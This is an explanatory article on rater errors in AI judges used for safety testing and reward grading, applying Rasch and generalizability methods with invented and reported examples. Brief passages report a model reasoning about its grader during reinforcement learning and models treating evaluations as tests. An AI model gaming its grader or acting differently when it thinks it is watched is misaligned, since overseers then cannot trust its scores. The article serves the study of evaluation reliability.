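# Halo, centrality, drift and subgroup bias in AI judges used for alignment oversight

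## AI judges as raters, and the errors raters make

An AI judge is a language model that scores or classifies an output, usually from another language model. Developers and safety researchers rely on AI judges because models produce far more text than people can read. The scores help developers decide whether a new model is safe to release and which behaviour to reward in training. An AI judge is a measuring instrument with errors of its own. Psychologists and educational testers have studied the errors of human raters for more than a century, and they found systematic patterns in how people mark essays and appraise employees. Some raters are always strict, some never use the top of the scale, and some judge everything about an essay or employee by one strong impression. Researchers call these patterns rater effects, meaning systematic variation in scores that comes from the rater and not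 from the thing rated. Here, "rater" means either a person or an AI judge.

### What goes into a judge, and what comes out

A judge receives an output (a single reply or the transcript of a long session), a rubric that describes what to look for, and a scale. It returns a number or a label, often with a short explanation. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes one such rubric from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. The judge scores evidence about the model's internal states from 1 to 10. A 1 means the state is absent, 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the state has no connection to what the model does, and 6 or more means the state shapes a concrete choice. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or above. For treating the situation as a test, that share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

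With a cut-off like this, a judge's small habits can distort the result. If a judge reads "weak" a little more generously, some 5s become 6s and the published percentage rises, even though the model under test has not changed.

Safety testing is the most obvious use of such scores. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It ran about 4,100 simulated sessions for each model, and an older model, Claude Mythos 5, scored them out of 10 on several dozen dimensions. These include cooperation with misuse and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, where a high score is bad. Almost every session gets a score on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance is also scored for political propaganda. For this reason, Anthropic treats the scores mainly as a way to compare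 models. If the judge is equally strict with two models, its strictness cancels out in the comparison, but most other rater effects do not cancel as completely.

Auditing is more exploratory. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses an "auditor" model to invent a user and a situation, hold a long conversation with the model under study, and rewind when that model pushes back. A judge model then scores the transcript "using a consistent rubric", according to the current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. At the launch, Anthropic said that researchers also use the scores to search and filter for the transcripts most worth reading, so if the judge scores a bad transcript too low, a human may never read it.

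During reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training uses the scores as rewards to strengthen whatever scored well. The grader can be a fixed rule or a language model, according to the Anthropic system card. The model can learn a grader's errors during training, whereas a judge's errors in evaluation produce a wrong report about the model. The system card also reports that early in Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about a grader in most of its long coding sessions. Another AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, produced this count by giving each transcript a yes-or-no label.

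### Three judges and ten replies

Some evaluations use several judges. According to the third-party reference page *Petri*, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by having Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 score each transcript, then averaging their scores. A smaller, invented example shows what can go wrong with this design.

Judges A, B and C score the same ten chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on harm, honesty and helpfulness, where 5 means most harmful, fully honest or most helpful. Each reply responds to an attack, which is an attempt to elicit something harmful. Replies 1 to 5 are in English and replies 6 to 10 are in Swahili. A panel of trusted people has also scored the replies, and Judge A's first set of scores matches the panel's exactly. The developer counts an attack as successful if the judge gives the reply a harm score of 4 or 5. By Judge A's scores, two of the ten attacks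 succeeded, so the attack success rate is 20%.

Severity is a rater's constant tendency to score lower or higher than other raters. On a harm scale, where high numbers are bad, a severe judge gives higher scores. Judge B scores every reply one point above the panel's harm score, which doubles the attack success rate from 20% to 40%.

Halo occurs when a rater's general impression of an output pulls the rater's scores on distinct criteria closer together. For example, reply 5 is a set of accurate but dangerous instructions. Judge C and the panel both give it a 4 for harm, but Judge C gives it only a 2 for honesty, while the panel gives it a 5.

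A judge shows centrality when it overuses the middle of the scale, which makes real differences look smaller. It shows range restriction when its scores cluster at any other point. Judge C gives only 2s and 3s for harm, so the attack success rate falls to zero.

Drift is a change in how a rater scores the same material from one occasion or version to another. For example, after Judge A's developer updates the underlying model, the new version scores the same ten replies, and every harm score above 1 drops by a point.

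Differential rater functioning means that a rater is stricter or more lenient with one subgroup of outputs than its general severity predicts. Judge B gives every English reply the same harm score as the panel but scores Swahili replies one point lower than the panel does, except when the panel's score is already the lowest on the scale.

Real judges can have several of these effects at once. The table switches them on one at a time.

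| Effect | Scores shown | Replies 1–5 (English) | Replies 6–10 (Swahili) | Correlation with Judge A's first scores | Replies at 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Judge A, harm | 1 1 2 3 4 | 1 1 2 3 4 | – | 2 |
| Severity | Judge B, harm | 2 2 3 4 5 | 2 2 3 4 5 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Centrality | Judge C, harm | 2 2 3 3 3 | 2 2 3 3 3 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Drift | Judge A after update, harm | 1 1 1 2 3 | 1 1 1 2 3 | 0.94 | 0 |
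| Differential functioning | Judge B, harm | 1 1 2 3 4 | 1 1 1 2 3 | 0.92 | 1 |
| None | Judge A, honesty | 5 4 2 4 5 | 4 5 4 2 5 | – | – |
| None | Judge A, helpfulness | 1 5 2 4 3 | 5 1 4 2 3 | – | – |
| Halo | Judge C, honesty | 5 5 4 3 2 | 5 5 4 3 2 | 0.00 | – |
| Halo | Judge C, helpfulness | 5 5 4 3 2 | 5 5 4 3 2 | 0.00 | – |

*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) reports that testers of human raters generally regard severity as the most pervasive and damaging effect. That ranking is less certain when a cut-off is applied. In the table, severity produces false alarms, which someone will probably investigate, whereas centrality and drift produce a clean result that is easy to accept. The drift row would even look like progress, since the attack success rate falls from 20% to zero on replies that have not changed.

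### Why agreement statistics miss these errors

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with another rater's and reporting one number, most often a correlation. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it ignores a constant shift. Judge B's severe scores correlate perfectly with Judge A's, even though the two judges disagree on all ten replies.

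Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, does better. Quadratic weighted kappa, which testers often use for ordered scales, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. For Judge B, the severe judge, it is 0.73, which counts as "substantial" under a common rule of thumb. The shift does lower the score, but anyone who looks only at the label would pass the judge.

Overall agreement statistics can also hide failures at the ends of the scale. Judge C's central scores are always within one point of Judge A's and correlate with them at 0.84, but they miss both harmful replies. If most outputs in a safety test are harmless, the few harmful ones contribute little to an average. Overall agreement can hide subgroup bias too. When Judge B is lenient only with Swahili, its weighted kappa against Judge A is 0.88, the highest in the example. Yet it agrees exactly with Judge A on all five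 English replies and only two of the five Swahili ones, and it misses the harmful Swahili reply.

Halo can be an exception, as when Judge C's honesty scores have no correlation with Judge A's, but only if the other judge is free of halo. Two judges with the same halo would agree on every honesty score and both be wrong. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reports something similar among human raters. In a 1975 study by Walter Borman, training raters to avoid halo made their ratings more accurate but lowered their agreement.

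Conclusions about rater errors can also depend on the choice of statistic. Saal and colleagues describe a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two different forms. One form had less halo when halo was measured by the correlations between criteria, but the other had less when it was measured by the spread of scores within each person's ratings. The results on severity and on agreement between raters also reversed depending on the statistic. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed ratings that 15 trained people had given to summaries of news articles on a scale where 7 meant excellent. On factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.50. The paper attributes the low kappa to skew, because most raters gave so many 7s that there was little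 variation for two raters to agree about. Neither statistic can show whether the summaries deserved the 7s or the raters could not tell the levels apart.

A judge can be checked against other raters alone or against trusted scores. Eckes calls the first an internal frame of reference and the second an external one. Without the human panel's scores, the table would show that Judge B rates a point higher than Judge A on harm, but not which judge is right. A human panel can be wrong too. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that AI developers often hire annotators through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects, and that these pools can be smaller and less well trained than those of the big testing companies. A few unusual raters can then skew the labels.

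Averaging several judges helps only if their errors differ, since three judges like Judge C would average to the same wrong answer as one. In the table, the mean of the first three harm rows is exactly 4 for replies 5 and 10 and below 4 for all the others. This is the right answer, because Judge B rates replies 5 and 10 too high and Judge C rates them too low.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

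*A Statistical Study of Literary Merit* (Frederic Wells, 1907), an early study of graders, treated each grader's judgment as another measurement with the same instrument. Wells took close agreement as a sign of accuracy, but only "in the absence of constant error". Much of the later work on raters is about what happens when constant error is present.

Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920 as a tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, which produces high correlations between ratings of supposedly different qualities. According to Saal and colleagues, terms for other errors followed gradually. Kingsbury wrote in 1922 of "high-low raters" and of a "fear of making distinctions", Kneeland introduced "lenient" in 1929, and Ford added "severe" in 1931. By the late 1970s, researchers used these terms widely but had not agreed on how to measure the errors. In more than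 20 articles from 1975 to 1977, Saal and colleagues found four different statistics for halo alone, one of which other researchers used to measure disagreement between raters. They proposed using "central tendency" only for ratings that cluster at the midpoint of the scale, and "range restriction" for ratings that cluster anywhere on it.

George Engelhard's 1994 study of essay marking brought severity, halo and centrality into the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the rater together. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford's *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) introduced the acronym for drift, which includes the effects of practice and fatigue. An AI judge does not tire, but its ratings can change suddenly if its developer replaces the model. The standard catalogue of rater errors is a two-part paper from 2003 and 2004. The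 first part, Myford and Wolfe's *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003), covers severity, central tendency, halo, differential severity and randomness.

### Random inconsistency, and preferences in pairwise comparison

Randomness doesn't quite fit in that list because it has no pattern to correct. For example, a judge might score the same reply five times and return 3, 4, 3, 3, 4. *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation* (Song, LeBeau and Lee, 2021) likewise includes random inaccuracy among rater effects, though it defines them as systematic variance. For AI judges, the distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Averaging many runs of one judge reduces random error but leaves severity, halo and centrality unchanged. A judge that returns identical scores on every run could still produce every row in the table.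 Adding a second, different rater can do more, and Song and colleagues found in simulations that double ratings reduced the damage from rater effects.

Many AI judges do not give scores at all. They see two replies and pick the better one, and evaluators worry that such a judge favours whichever reply comes first, or whichever is longer. Length is easy to restate as a rater effect. If the judge also gives long replies higher scores one at a time than trusted raters do, then long replies are a subgroup and the preference is differential rater functioning. (The trusted scores matter here, since longer replies are sometimes just better.)

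Position bias depends on the order in which the judge sees the replies, so it disappears when the judge sees only one. It becomes a rater effect when that order correlates with a property of the outputs. If an evaluator always shows the new model's reply first, a judge that favours the first slot is in practice lenient towards the new model. If the evaluator runs every pair in both orders, the preference no longer helps either model. It looks like inconsistency instead, because the judge chooses one reply in the first order and the other in the second.

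## How the two measurement models separate a rater from what is rated

A low average from a rater can mean that the rater is severe or that the outputs were poor. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes analyses the marks that 18 raters gave in a German writing exam. Raters 14 and 10 gave almost the same average mark, 3.45 and 3.48 on a scale from 2 to 5. But rater 14 had marked better essays than most, and rater 10 weaker ones. After adjusting for this, Eckes put their averages at 3.15 and 3.94, so rater 14 was one of the strictest in the group and rater 10 was fairly lenient.

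Eckes made this adjustment with a many-facet Rasch model. That model measures individual raters, whereas generalizability theory estimates how much the raters in a pool vary and predicts how reliable the scores would be with more raters, outputs or repeats.

### The many-facet Rasch equation

Suppose that several judges score chatbot replies from 1 to 4 on honesty and on helpfulness, where 4 is best. The model gives the log-odds that a reply gets a score of k and not the score just below it, k − 1:

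ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability of a score of k.
- θ (theta) is the quality of the reply.
- β (beta) is the difficulty of the criterion. If replies get high scores for honesty less easily than for helpfulness, honesty has the higher β.
- α (alpha) is the severity of the judge.
- τₖ (tau) is the threshold for a score of k. When θ − β − α equals τₖ, scores of k and k − 1 are equally likely.

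All four terms on the right are in logits, the units of log-odds. One more logit of quality multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7, and one more logit of severity divides them by the same factor.

The equation separates the judge from the reply because its terms are additive. If we subtract Judge B's equation from Judge A's for the same reply and criterion, the quality, difficulty and threshold cancel, leaving only the difference between the two judges' severities. If the model is right, that difference is the same whichever replies both judges rate.

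Suppose a reply has a quality of 2.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5 and the judge has a severity of 1.0, so θ − β − α is 0.5. The thresholds for scores of 2, 3 and 4 are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. Subtracting each threshold from 0.5 gives the log-odds of each step up the scale, which is 2.0 from 1 to 2, 0.5 from 2 to 3, and −1.0 from 3 to 4.

The probability of each score depends on the sum of the steps that lead to it. These sums are 0 for a score of 1, 2.0 for a 2, 2.5 for a 3 and 1.5 for a 4. Raising e to each sum gives 1, 7.39, 12.18 and 4.48, which add up to 25.05. Dividing each value by 25.05 gives probabilities of 4% for a 1, 29% for a 2, 49% for a 3 and 18% for a 4.

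Weighting each score by its probability gives an expected score of 2.80. The same steps give 3.34 for a judge of average severity (α = 0). The second number is close to what Rasch analysts call a fair average, which is the score the work would get from an average rater on a criterion of average difficulty. Using the fair average instead of the raw average can change decisions. One candidate in the German exam had a raw average of 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but a fair average of 4.84, which rounds to level 5, the top of the scale.

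On a harm scale, where severity raises the scores, the analyst has to reverse them first or read α as leniency.

Nobody knows θ, β, α or τ in advance, so software estimates them together by searching for the values that best account for the observed scores. The Council of Europe chapter cites a rule of thumb that stable results need at least 30 scores for each rater, output or criterion, and at least 10 for each point on the scale. A safety test in which judges almost never use the top harm score can easily have fewer than 10 scores at that point.

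### Fixing zero, and linking the raters

The equation depends only on differences, so if every reply were one logit better and every judge one logit more severe, all the probabilities would stay the same. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point. Eckes set the raters' average severity to zero, which is a common choice. A judge at zero is then as strict as the panel's average. To measure severity against a human standard instead, the analyst can include trusted human scores as one more rater and fix that rater's severity at zero.

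Raters do not all have to score the same outputs, but shared outputs must connect them. The Council of Europe chapter gives an example with four raters and ten exam candidates. Nine candidates have one rater each, and all four raters mark the tenth. That one candidate is enough to put the four raters on a single scale. In another version, raters 1 and 2 share some candidates and raters 3 and 4 share others, but the two pairs have no candidate in common. The analyst can then compare rater 1 with rater 2 but not with rater 3, even though this version collects more scores.

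The same thing can happen in a safety evaluation if one judge scores all the transcripts of an old model and another scores all the transcripts of its successor. If the successor gets lower harm scores, it may be safer or its judge may be more lenient, and those scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations. This is easy to avoid with AI judges, because every judge can score every transcript.

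### Residuals, fit and interactions

After fitting the model, the analyst calculates a residual for each score by subtracting the expected score from the observed one. In the example above, the expected score was 2.80, and the model implies a standard deviation of about 0.77 around it. If the judge gives a 1, the residual is −1.80, or −2.3 standard deviations. Analysts usually treat residuals of more than 2 standard deviations in either direction as unexpected.

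Two statistics summarise each rater's residuals. Outfit is the plain average of the squared standardised residuals, so a few very unexpected scores can raise it a lot. Infit gives more weight to scores where the model predicts more variation, so it reacts less to isolated outliers and more to an accumulation of unexpected scores. Both have an expected value of 1. A value well above 1 means the rater is more erratic than the model predicts, while a value well below 1 means the rater is more predictable than the model implies, which can be a symptom of halo or centrality. A common rule accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, although some researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3, and a value outside the accepted range does not identify the cause of the misfit.

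The basic equation gives each judge one severity for everything. To test whether a judge is stricter in one place than another, the analyst adds an interaction term, such as one for each pairing of judge and language or judge and criterion. The software estimates the main terms first, holds them fixed, and then estimates how far each pairing departs from what they predict. Dividing that departure by its standard error gives a test statistic, and values beyond 2 deserve a closer look.

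In the German exam, 10 of the 54 rater-criterion pairs passed that mark, whereas chance alone would produce about three. The raters were harsh on some criteria and generous on others, so a single severity for each rater was only an approximation. Eckes also tested whether any rater treated men and women differently and found no sign of it.

### What the Rasch model assumes

The model assumes that each output has one underlying quality, which all the criteria reflect. This is plausible for an exam in German writing but less so for chatbot replies scored on harm and honesty, since a reply can be both honest and harmful. A single θ would blend harm and honesty and describe neither. The analyst can fit a separate model for each criterion or use a version with several dimensions, but the results are harder to combine into one verdict.

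The model also assumes that the effects are additive. A judge is equally severe, in logits, on good and bad outputs unless the analyst includes interaction terms.

The third assumption is that the residuals are independent. Once the model has accounted for quality, difficulty and severity, knowing one score should not help predict another. This assumption can easily fail with AI judges, for example when a judge scores five criteria in a single response, or when an analyst enters ten repeats by the same judge as if they came from ten judges.

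*The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) explains that having several raters read the same answer also breaks this assumption. In an exam, θ usually stands for the ability of a student who answers several questions, and the Rasch model treats every rating of every answer as new evidence about that ability. As more raters mark the same answers, the precision of the ability estimate appears to increase without limit, even though the student has answered no more questions. Simulations have shown that even two raters per answer make the standard errors too small. Molenaar et al. (2021) point out that estimating each rater's severity does not solve this.

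For a safety evaluation, the "student" is the model under test and its replies are the answers. A hundred judges reading the same 20 replies can measure precisely how harmful those replies are, but having more judges adds no information about how the model would respond to other prompts. Patz and colleagues correct the error by adding a layer to the measurement model for the true quality of each answer. They note that generalizability theory has always included this layer.

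### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory usually works with the scores themselves rather than log-odds. It treats a score as an overall mean plus a set of effects, one for each thing that varies and one for each combination of these things. If the effects are uncorrelated, their variances, called variance components, sum to the total variance of the scores.

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) uses an invented writing test in which every student answers every essay prompt and every rater marks every essay. The variance components are 0.25 for students, 0.06 for prompts, 0.02 for raters, 0.15 for the combination of student and prompt, 0.04 for student and rater, zero for prompt and rater, and 0.12 for all three together plus random noise. The 0.02 means raters differ little in severity. The 0.15 means students rank quite differently from one prompt to the next, so one essay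 is a poor guide to how well a student writes.

A G study ("G" for generalizability) estimates these components. A D study ("D" for decision) then uses them to predict how other designs would perform, by dividing each component by the number of conditions the new design averages over. With three prompts and two raters, the student-and-prompt component falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the student-and-rater component from 0.04 to 0.02, and the last component from 0.12 to 0.02, because each student now has six scores.

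These three add up to 0.09, which is the relative error, the part that can change how students rank against each other. Absolute error also includes the differences between prompts and between raters, here 0.02 and 0.01, which brings it to 0.12. A strict rater who marks everyone lowers every mark without changing the ranking. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between students divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error, 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74. The index of dependability uses absolute error instead, 0.25 / 0.37 = 0.68.

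The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, applies the same distinction to AI judges. Absolute error is the relevant error for an attack success rate, because that rate depends on the level of the scores and not just their ranking.

What a coefficient means depends partly on the object of measurement, the thing whose differences count as real. In most studies of AI judges, this is the single output. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses the system under evaluation, because a benchmark is meant to compare systems. Some of the variation between outputs then counts as error. That paper and the Stanford chapter also stress the need for repeated scoring. If each judge scores each output only once, a judge's unusual view of one output can't be distinguished from random noise.

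The usual formulas also treat the judges as a random sample from a larger pool. This suits a developer who could have picked any of a dozen judges and wants to know how much the choice matters. If a developer has already chosen one judge, its severity is a fixed bias in every score. A coefficient indicates the typical size of such biases, but measuring the chosen judge's bias requires a many-facet Rasch model or a direct comparison with trusted scores.

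### Twelve judges and 977 essays

In August 2026, Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* applied both methods to AI judges. The main data are 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored every essay three times. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had marked each essay. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The calls to the judges cost about $460 in total.

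The judges differed widely in severity. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points, or more than a full scoring step on every competency. The judges' correlations with the human scores varied little, from .47 to .56. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge furthest from the human level, had a slightly higher correlation than Llama 3.3 (.53 against .50).

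The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from online marking platforms, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them. These scores are a rough standard, so the judges' absolute severity is uncertain. The 219-point spread between the judges does not depend on the human scores, because all twelve judges scored the same essays.

The English essays allow a better comparison with people. The average marks of the two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the strictest and the most lenient judge was 15% to 33%, depending on the set of essays. The gap between the extremes of eleven judges will usually exceed the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' was 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'. Trained people are not always this close. In the German exam, the adjusted averages of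 the strictest and the most lenient rater were 1.23 points apart on a scale 3 points long.

Severity also depended on the wording of the rubric. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the judges' order from strict to lenient stayed nearly the same for the Portuguese rubric (a rank correlation of .89) but changed more for the English one (.56). An estimate of a judge's severity therefore applies only to the prompt it was measured with, and a developer who rewrites the prompt should measure severity again.

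The Rasch model fitted these data badly. Infit values ran from .11 to .78, which means the scores were much more predictable than the model allows. Sunkavalli attributes this to dependence between the scores a judge gives to the same essay, which the audit's halo analysis measures directly. Sunkavalli therefore uses the model only as a description and checks every conclusion about severity against simple averages. These averages work because every judge scored every essay, so the quality of the essays cancels out when judges are compared.

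The variance components show how much these differences affect a single score. The first column below lists the components that Sunkavalli reports. The other two columns and the coefficients follow from Brennan's rule, with differences between prompts and between essays counted as real.

| Component | One judge, one score | One judge, ten scores | Three judges, one score each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 836 | 836 | 836 |
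| Essay | 13,716 | 13,716 | 13,716 |
| Judge | 4,048 | 4,048 | 1,349 |
| Judge by prompt | 245 | 245 | 82 |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 3,471 | 1,157 |
| Replication | 1,877 | 188 | 626 |
| Absolute error (last four rows) | 9,641 | 7,952 | 3,214 |
| Absolute dependability | .60 | .65 | .82 |
| Relative coefficient | .72 | .79 | .89 |

For one judge scoring once, real differences account for 14,552 of a total variance of 24,193, a dependability of .60. The square root of the absolute error is 98 points, so a typical score is about that far from the average of all such judges. Asking the same judge ten times helps little because it reduces only the replication component, and even unlimited repeats would leave dependability at .65. Using three different judges raises dependability much more, with fewer calls, because the differences between judges partly average out.

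Sunkavalli's own coefficient counts only replication as error, so it measures only whether a judge agrees with itself. It looks far more reassuring, at .80 or higher after a single score for nine of the judges and after two scores for the other three. The coefficient also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Sunkavalli used 0.7, which caused between 38% and 100% of the replication variance, depending on the judge. At temperature zero, one judge gave identical scores every time.

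Three judges can reach .82 and still be wrong, because the figure is calculated by taking the average of the whole pool as the truth. The average of these twelve judges is 88 points below the human reference.

The exact shares of variance also depend on which essays were used. Sunkavalli sampled them by human score from only eight prompts, and notes that a plain random sample could have given the essays a larger share and the judges a smaller one.

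### Why judges matter less in some studies

In two other studies, differences in severity between AI judges account for very little of the variance. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two experienced human raters and seven AI raters score 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese. The AI raters were models from 2022 to 2024, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their severity component was 0.036 for stories and zero for emails, compared with 0.091 and 0.096 for the human raters. In other words, the AI raters differed less in severity than two trained people did. (The zero is best read as "small", since the sample is small and the paper replaces negative estimates with zero.)

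But the AI raters disagreed much more about which students were better. The last component, which mixes the three-way interaction of student, task and rater with random noise, was 0.311 for stories and 0.396 for emails with AI raters, compared with 0.068 and 0.088 with human raters. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for human raters and .71 for AI raters. This pattern is nearly the opposite of the one in the Portuguese essays, where severity was the largest source of error.

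Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found even smaller differences in severity, and in this study the judges also agreed about the answers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded the answers, which made six judges. The answer accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, the judge for 0.2%, and the combination of the two for 4.3%.

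Some of the gap between 0.2% and Sunkavalli's 16.7% comes from how the shares were calculated. Lin averaged three scores from each judge first, which removes most of the random noise. The answers also came from 24 different questions, so differences in question difficulty count as differences between answers. But a large gap remains in the raw scores. The average scores from Lin's six judges differed by at most 3% of full marks, while Sunkavalli's judges spread over 22% of the scale.

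The best explanation is the official answer. Lin had the judges grade the same answers to twelve of the questions again with less guidance. With the full rubric, reliability (the share of variance in a single judge's scores due to real differences between answers) was .880. With the official answer but no criteria or levels, it was .888. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to .628 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. A judge with an official answer mostly has to check for a match, but a judge without one has to decide what deserves a high score, as Sunkavalli's judges did.

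Song, Lee and Jiao gave each AI rater sample responses at several score levels, whereas Sunkavalli describes only a written rubric. Seeing what a 3 or a 5 looks like could make judges similarly severe without helping them agree on which of two similar essays is better. That would fit the results and may be part of the explanation, but neither study compared scoring with and without samples.

The choice of judges probably matters too. Lin's six judges are two models at different settings, and the stronger models used in a check came from the same two developers. But models from the same developer can still differ in severity, as two successive versions of Claude Sonnet did by 133 points in Sunkavalli's audit.

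Reliability can be low simply because most outputs get much the same score, as with the kappa for news summaries in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's study. Reliability was only .466 on six of Lin's questions, for which the examiners had published no rubric. The judges disagreed about as much on these as on the questions with detailed rubrics (by 0.080 of full marks, compared with 0.085 to 0.092), but they gave every answer nearly the same score. Most of these questions asked for essays, and Lin's judges gave the six writers' essays similar scores whatever guidance they had, but Lin could not tell why without human marks.

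Most safety judging has no official answer, so Sunkavalli's results are probably the better guide to it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) supports this. It had three judges classify 141 replies from AILuminate, a test of whether models give unsafe responses. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, and the combination of judge and reply for another 16.7%. These shares are not comparable with those for single essays, because averaging over 141 replies reduces the effect of any one reply but not the effect of the judges' severity. In a longer test with the same judges, severity would make up an even larger share of the remaining error.

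## Halo: one impression colouring every criterion

An AI judge that gives a reply full marks for honesty, clarity and tone may be right about all three. Good replies are often good in several ways, so scores on different criteria tend to rise and fall together even when the judge considers each one separately. Researchers call this true halo. Illusory halo is the extra similarity that comes from the rater. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) lists three possible causes: a general impression affects every score, one striking feature such as neat handwriting dominates, or the rater does not understand how the criteria differ.

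### Why a raw correlation is not enough

The correlation between scores on two criteria can reflect both true and illusory halo. In the invented example with ten replies, Judge C gave each reply the same score for honesty and helpfulness, while the trusted panel's scores for the two had zero correlation, so Judge C's halo was clearly illusory. But if half the replies had come from an excellent model and half from a very poor one, an accurate judge's scores would also have been highly correlated.

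A low correlation between criteria can also mislead. Dangerous instructions can do more harm when they are more accurate, so if a judge scores them for accuracy and harmlessness, with 5 the best score on both, the correct scores are negatively correlated. Strong halo might raise that correlation to zero, and the judge would then seem to score the two criteria separately.

In the audit of twelve AI essay judges, Sunkavalli found average raw correlations between scores on the five competencies of .48 to .79, depending on the judge, compared with .64 for the human scores. Sunkavalli does not count these correlations as evidence of halo, since students who write well tend to do well on every competency.

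Eckes and Jin describe two older ways to separate true from illusory halo. One is to compare a rater's correlations with those of experts, but experts are expensive and may have some halo themselves. The other is to give each criterion to a different rater. This prevents one person's impression from spreading across the criteria, but several raters can still react to the same feature of an essay. The fit statistics of a Rasch model are also inconclusive, because halo can push them in either direction. It makes a rater's scores too predictable and pushes fit below 1 when the criteria are about equally difficult, but pushes fit above 1 when they differ a lot in difficulty.

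### What several judges reveal that one cannot

A simplified version of the Rasch model, in score points instead of log-odds, makes the problem clearer:

score = quality − difficulty − severity + impression + noise

The new term, impression, is the halo. The argument about when an analyst can detect it has four steps.

1. Halo adds a term that is specific to one judge and one output and is the same on every criterion. The standard model has no such term.
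2. With a single judge, quality and impression appear only as a sum. A reply with a quality of 3 and an impression of +1 gets the same scores as a reply with a quality of 4 and an impression of 0. No analysis of that judge's scores alone can tell the two apart.
3. With several judges, quality is common to all of them but impressions differ. If Judge C likes a reply more than the others do, all of C's scores for it are above what the model expects. If C dislikes a reply, they are all below. Over many replies, C's residuals on the different criteria therefore correlate.
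4. If all the judges share an impression, the model counts it as quality and the residuals show nothing.

Residual correlations are better evidence of halo than raw ones, but they depend on the model's assumption that each output has a single level of quality. If two of five criteria really are more closely related than the rest, their residuals will correlate even without halo. A judge that spreads its scores more widely than the others will also appear to have halo, because it scores good outputs above expectation on every criterion and bad ones below.

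### Sorting raters into two classes

Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater’s illusory halo effects*, take a different approach. They assume that there are normal raters and halo raters, and give each class its own equation:

- Normal rater: ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − (β + τₖ) − α
- Halo rater: ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − (β\* + τₖ\*) − α

As before, θ is quality and α is severity. The difficulty β and the thresholds τₖ depend on the criterion for a normal rater, whereas a halo rater's β\* and τₖ\* are the same on every criterion, as if the rubric had only one. The software estimates the probability that each rater belongs to the halo class.

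If high scores are hard to get for honesty but easy for tone, a rater who scores both alike is probably merging them. If the two criteria were equally difficult, a normal rater would also give similar scores, and the model could not tell the two kinds of rater apart. In simulations, the model classified over 99% of raters correctly.

Eckes and Jin applied this model to two rounds of a German writing exam. They found no clear halo raters in the round with 18 raters, which Eckes had analysed earlier. In the other round, where 12 raters scored nine criteria, three raters had halo probabilities of .95 or more with small standard errors. But the halo model did not fit either set of scores better than the ordinary model, and switching between the two changed candidates' ranks by only about one place on average. Using a centrality model had changed the same candidates' ranks by about four places.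 Eckes and Jin warn that they may have missed halo effects because each rater scored few essays (19 to 68) and many of the criteria were similarly difficult.

Jin and Chiu found that ignoring halo distorted the estimates of rater severity and criterion difficulty but not the estimates for the people being rated. This is reassuring for an exam with one overall result, but less so for a safety rubric, where the honesty score matters in its own right and an accurate overall estimate can hide a serious error.

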